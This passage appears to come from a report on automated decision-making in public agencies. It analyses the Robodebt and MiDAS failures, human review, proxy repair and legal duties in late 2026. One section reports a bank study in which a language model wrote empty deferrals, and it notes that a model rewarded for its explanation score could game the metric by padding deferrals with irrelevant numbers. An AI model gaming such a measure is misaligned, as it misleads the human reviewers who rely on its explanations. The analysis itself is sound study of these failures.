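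Complaints that come mostly from one group are also worth investigating, but the agency has to compare them with the number of checks each group receives. If traders make 30 of 40 complaints and receive 70 of 100 checks, they complain only a little more per check than everyone else. The managers should then ask why so many checks fall on traders. The number of complaints also depends on whether people know how to make them. A group with an active campaign may complain about minor problems, while people who struggle to read the agency's letters may not report serious ones.

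When people manipulate their scores to pass a known threshold, the scores bunch there. In the training grant example, the threshold is 50, and half the applicants could add up to 2 points and the others up to 1. The agency would see about 150 extra applicants at exactly 50 and nobody between 49 and 50. However, applicants who took a course to reach the threshold would produce the same pattern. The benefit checks have no published threshold, so the scores of claimants who hide changes in their circumstances would be spread across the whole range instead of bunching.

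### Averaged earnings in Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, produced several of these signals but still ran for years. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the judge Kyrou (2024) describes how it worked. Many people on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because their payments depended on how much they earned. The scheme took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly between fortnights. If the result was higher than the person had reported, they had to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or the department judged their explanation inadequate, it assumed an overpayment, usually added a 10 per cent "recovery fee" and began collecting.

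Averaging is accurate only when wages are steady. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no earnings. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. Averaging gives earnings of A$500 a fortnight, which implies an overpayment of A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would be charged A$2,275, or about A$2,500 with the fee, despite never having been overpaid.

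The department had used the same tax data before. Its officers had picked out the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the claimant and the employer for more information. A discrepancy was a good reason to ask questions, and the officers' enquiries kept many errors from becoming debts. Robodebt removed that step and left claimants to disprove the figure. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, the aim was to begin as many cases in a week as the department had usually handled in a year. Averaging was flawed from the start, but it did far more damage once the department pursued volume and treated the average as the debt.

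In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government admitted in the case that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging tax data.

It had received warnings. In December 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal that heard first appeals questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. Together, these amount to only about one decision for every 800 people affected. The Canberra Times opinion piece *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians* describes thousands who never challenged their debts because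 they could not imagine that the welfare agency had got things so wrong.

The department corrected the individual debts but kept the rule. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge this decision, but the department did not mention it in later cases. First-level decisions were not published, so other claimants could not find it. In May 2018 an official recommended against challenging another ruling because doing so would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

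Overload and poor organisation were also to blame. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read the 2017 decision. She told the royal commission into the scheme that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That workload justifies leaving some decisions unread, but not one that declared the whole method unlawful. The royal commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior staff.

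Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) criticised the system's usability, transparency and testing. But the same investigation found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) later reported "significant progress" on its recommendations, months before the government stopped relying on averaging alone.

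The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out the 2014 legal advice and by claiming that the plan had changed enough to need no new law. Another official had misled the social services department in 2015 by saying that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct but did not refer either person for prosecution, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. An outside monitor that has to rely on the agency to choose its evidence is therefore not independent in practice.

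The government ended the scheme in 2020 and refunded or cancelled the debts. It paid a further A$112 million in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the number of registered claimants at about 125,000, which makes the average share A$3,800. Claimants who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments will not begin until mid-2028.

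The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of that is A$1.76 billion in debts, more than half of which the government had never collected. Refunds of the A$751 million it did collect and the two payouts total about A$1.34 billion.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to compare claimants' records with employers' reports and look for discrepancies. Like Robodebt, MiDAS sometimes spread earnings evenly over a period, in this case a quarter, so it could assign wages to weeks when the person had not worked.

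MiDAS then sent the claimant a short questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information. If they did not reply within ten days, the software could record fraud without any officer looking at the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. The software treated a missing reply as evidence of intent, even if the claimant had never seen the questionnaire. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

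The agency later reviewed about 62,800 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. The software had made about 40,200 of them alone, and 85 per cent of those were wrong. An earlier review of some of these cases had found that 93 per cent were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,600 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. Altogether, the agency had wrongly accused people of fraud in about 44,000 cases.

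Income from penalties grew from a few million dollars to tens of millions while the system ran. The increase could have prompted someone to ask whether fraud had really become so common, but to a budget office it looked like success. Appeals were a weak signal because people who missed the questionnaire often missed the fraud notice too, and learned of it only when the state took their money, after the appeal deadline had passed.

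Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued. It refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that claimants could seek damages for breaches of their rights under the state constitution. The state then agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024. The settlement covered roughly 3,000 people, a minority of those wrongly accused.

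### What human review adds

The Michigan figures suggest that human involvement reduces errors, but the error rate was still 44 per cent in the cases that staff handled. Those cases may also have differed from the rest, which weakens the comparison.

Reviewers add information when they can find out something that isn't in the software's data, for example by phoning an employer. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data used to calculate it has little reason to disagree. Even the doctors in the health-risk audit did little to correct the software's bias. Reviewers can also share the software's faults. The Dutch tax staff, for example, had instructions to treat nationality as a sign of fraud.

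How often reviewers overturn decisions is a poor guide to whether they help. Suppose 20 per cent of the software's decisions are wrong and reviewers overturn 10 per cent of all decisions. If they overturn 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 2.5 per cent of the right ones, review reduces the error rate from 20 to 14 per cent. If they overturn 10 per cent of each, the error rate rises to 26 per cent. An agency can check whether review is reducing errors by mixing files for which it already knows the right answer into the reviewers' ordinary work.

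Language models complicate review because they can write the explanation that the reviewer reads. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, tested this at the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander. They gave 300 invented banking cases, such as credit applications and fraud alerts, to the model Llama 3.1 70B. The model could approve a case, approve it with conditions, decline it, escalate it or defer it. The human reviewer learns from a useful deferral what is missing and why it matters.

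When the model had only a written policy to follow, 27 per cent of its deferrals were essentially empty. In one, it wrote that the case needed further review "due to the complexity of the situation" but gave no details of the case. Reordering the fields and softening the description of the risk, while keeping the figures the same, changed the decision in a third of cases.

The researchers then added fixed rules outside the model, such as automatic deferral of any case whose file was less than 15 per cent complete. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7 per cent and accuracy rose from 42 to 91 per cent. These gains are less impressive than they look:

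- The researchers gave every deferral that a fixed rule produced a perfect score for its explanation. Among those the model still wrote itself, about 41 per cent were empty.
- The "correct" decisions also came from rules about risk, warning flags and completeness, which favours a system that uses similar rules.
- The model made few deferrals under the written policy, so the difference between 27 and 7 per cent was not statistically significant. When the researchers removed information from the files, the difference was larger (45 against 9 per cent) and significant.

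In that last test, the system with fixed rules made the right decision only 39 per cent of the time. Because a system can clearly explain a wrong decision, the agency has to check both that the explanations are clear and that the decisions are correct.

The study's measure of empty deferrals is easy to game. It gives points for features such as a number, a mention of risk or a length of more than 30 words. The deferral about "complexity" scored 0.25 for specificity, just below the pass mark of 0.3, and including any number would have added 0.1 and made it pass. The measure was adequate for a model that was not rewarded for its score, but a bank that rewarded a model for high scores would soon get deferrals full of irrelevant numbers.

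The rate of human review can become a proxy in the same way. Suppose an officer has 400 minutes for reviews and one decision in five is wrong. If each review takes 20 minutes and catches 60 per cent of errors, the officer reviews 20 decisions and corrects 2.4 on average. If managers cut the time to 5 minutes to get more reviews, the officer reviews 80 decisions but, with no time for a telephone call, might catch only 10 per cent of errors and correct 1.6. The managers could report four times as many reviews, although more people would be left with a wrong decision. The agency should use a random sample of reviewed files to measure how many errors reviewers correct, and set the number of reviews accordingly.

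### Changing the proxy or stopping

Once a warning turns out to be correct, the managers can change the objective or stop pursuing it. Neth examines both options and concludes that neither fully solves the problem, because each requires knowledge the controller may lack.

The more ambitious repair is to change the proxy as features gain or lose importance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, given compactness, a version of this eventually reaches the best feasible state. At each stage, the proxy covers the features that currently bring the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the optimiser holds all other features constant.

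Suppose utility is x + y + z, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24, and the current state is (4, 2, 2), with a utility of 8. The best state is (3, 3, 3), with a utility of 9. Feature x adds the least utility per unit of resources, so the first proxy is x + y, with z held at 2. Optimising it makes x and y equal at about 3.32 and raises utility to 8.64. Now z adds the most utility per unit of resources, so the next proxy is x + z, with y held constant, and utility reaches 8.94. A third round raises it to 8.98. If the optimiser had been free to reduce z to zero in the first round, utility would have fallen to about 7.05, below the starting value of 8.

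Neth objects that the controller must be able to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, and must hold constant things it may not be able to measure. If it could do this, it would hardly need a proxy. The objection is right for a system that needs these measurements continuously, but too severe for one that people revise once a year, because measuring a goal in a sample takes much less work than measuring it in every case. The benefits agency can't follow 10,000 households for six months, but it can interview 50. If the interviews show that hardship has become the main source of harm, the agency can give suspensions more weight in next year's ranking. It still won't learn about harms that its interviewers don't ask about.

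Changing the measure often makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next, and people have to work out what the agency now wants from them. Managers who are free to change the measure can also choose whichever one makes them look successful. The agency should therefore record its reasons for a change before it sees what results the new measure would have given.

The more modest repair is to pursue the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop and look for a better one. The controller needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, which is much less than the first repair requires. Unlike stopping a training run early, this method is applied while the system is already affecting people. Neth points out that the method may never improve on the starting point, since utility could fall at once. It can still limit the damage if someone notices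 the fall in time.

Delay is one obstacle to stopping a harmful system. If the software starts to do more harm than good in April and the harm shows up as rent arrears six months later, the agency will go on harming people until at least October. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, 32 months passed between Carney's ruling and the end of routine averaging, mostly because of decisions to carry on despite the evidence. Neth mentions that an agency may keep optimising a failing proxy for legal or institutional reasons but leaves this outside the model, though it was the main problem in Robodebt.

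The other obstacle is working out why arrears change. They may rise because rents have gone up, or stay level because a stronger economy hides the harm. The agency can deal with this by letting officers choose 20 of the 100 checks every year. If arrears rise equally in both groups, the software is probably not the cause. Like the earlier trial, this comparison would reveal a serious failure but not a gradual decline.

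The managers also need to allow for chance. If they stopped whenever a year's result was lower than the last, they would stop a stable system about half the time. The evidence required should depend on the action. A few credible reports of wrongful suspensions should be enough to pause suspensions, since officers can still ask for documents and correct payments later, but abandoning the software should take stronger evidence. A credible ruling that the method is unlawful should stop new decisions under it until a court settles the question.

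Stopping a system doesn't help the people it has already harmed. To find them, the agency must keep a record of the data, model version and rule behind each decision. When someone wins an appeal because a rule was faulty, officers can search for everyone else that rule was applied to, whether or not they complained.

### Duties in force in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or consent, people can ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the result. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a nominal human signature may not avoid the rules. The EU's AI Act adds duties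 to monitor high-risk systems, including many used for public benefits, and a right to an explanation. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so they may not bind agencies from that date.

The UK relaxed its version of the European rules in February 2026, when the relevant parts of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Decisions are exempt from these requirements only if a person was meaningfully involved in them.

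Australia replaced its appeals tribunal in October 2024. According to Kyrou, the legislation requires the new tribunal to publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president to inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people.

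Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider such a law and a body to audit these systems. It also wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The government accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, but in March 2026 a member of parliament was still calling for legislation (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

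An agency is not obliged to follow a tribunal's decisions just because they are published. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the social services department recalculated another set of debts. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced in October that it would instead review those debts using its own interpretation of the law.
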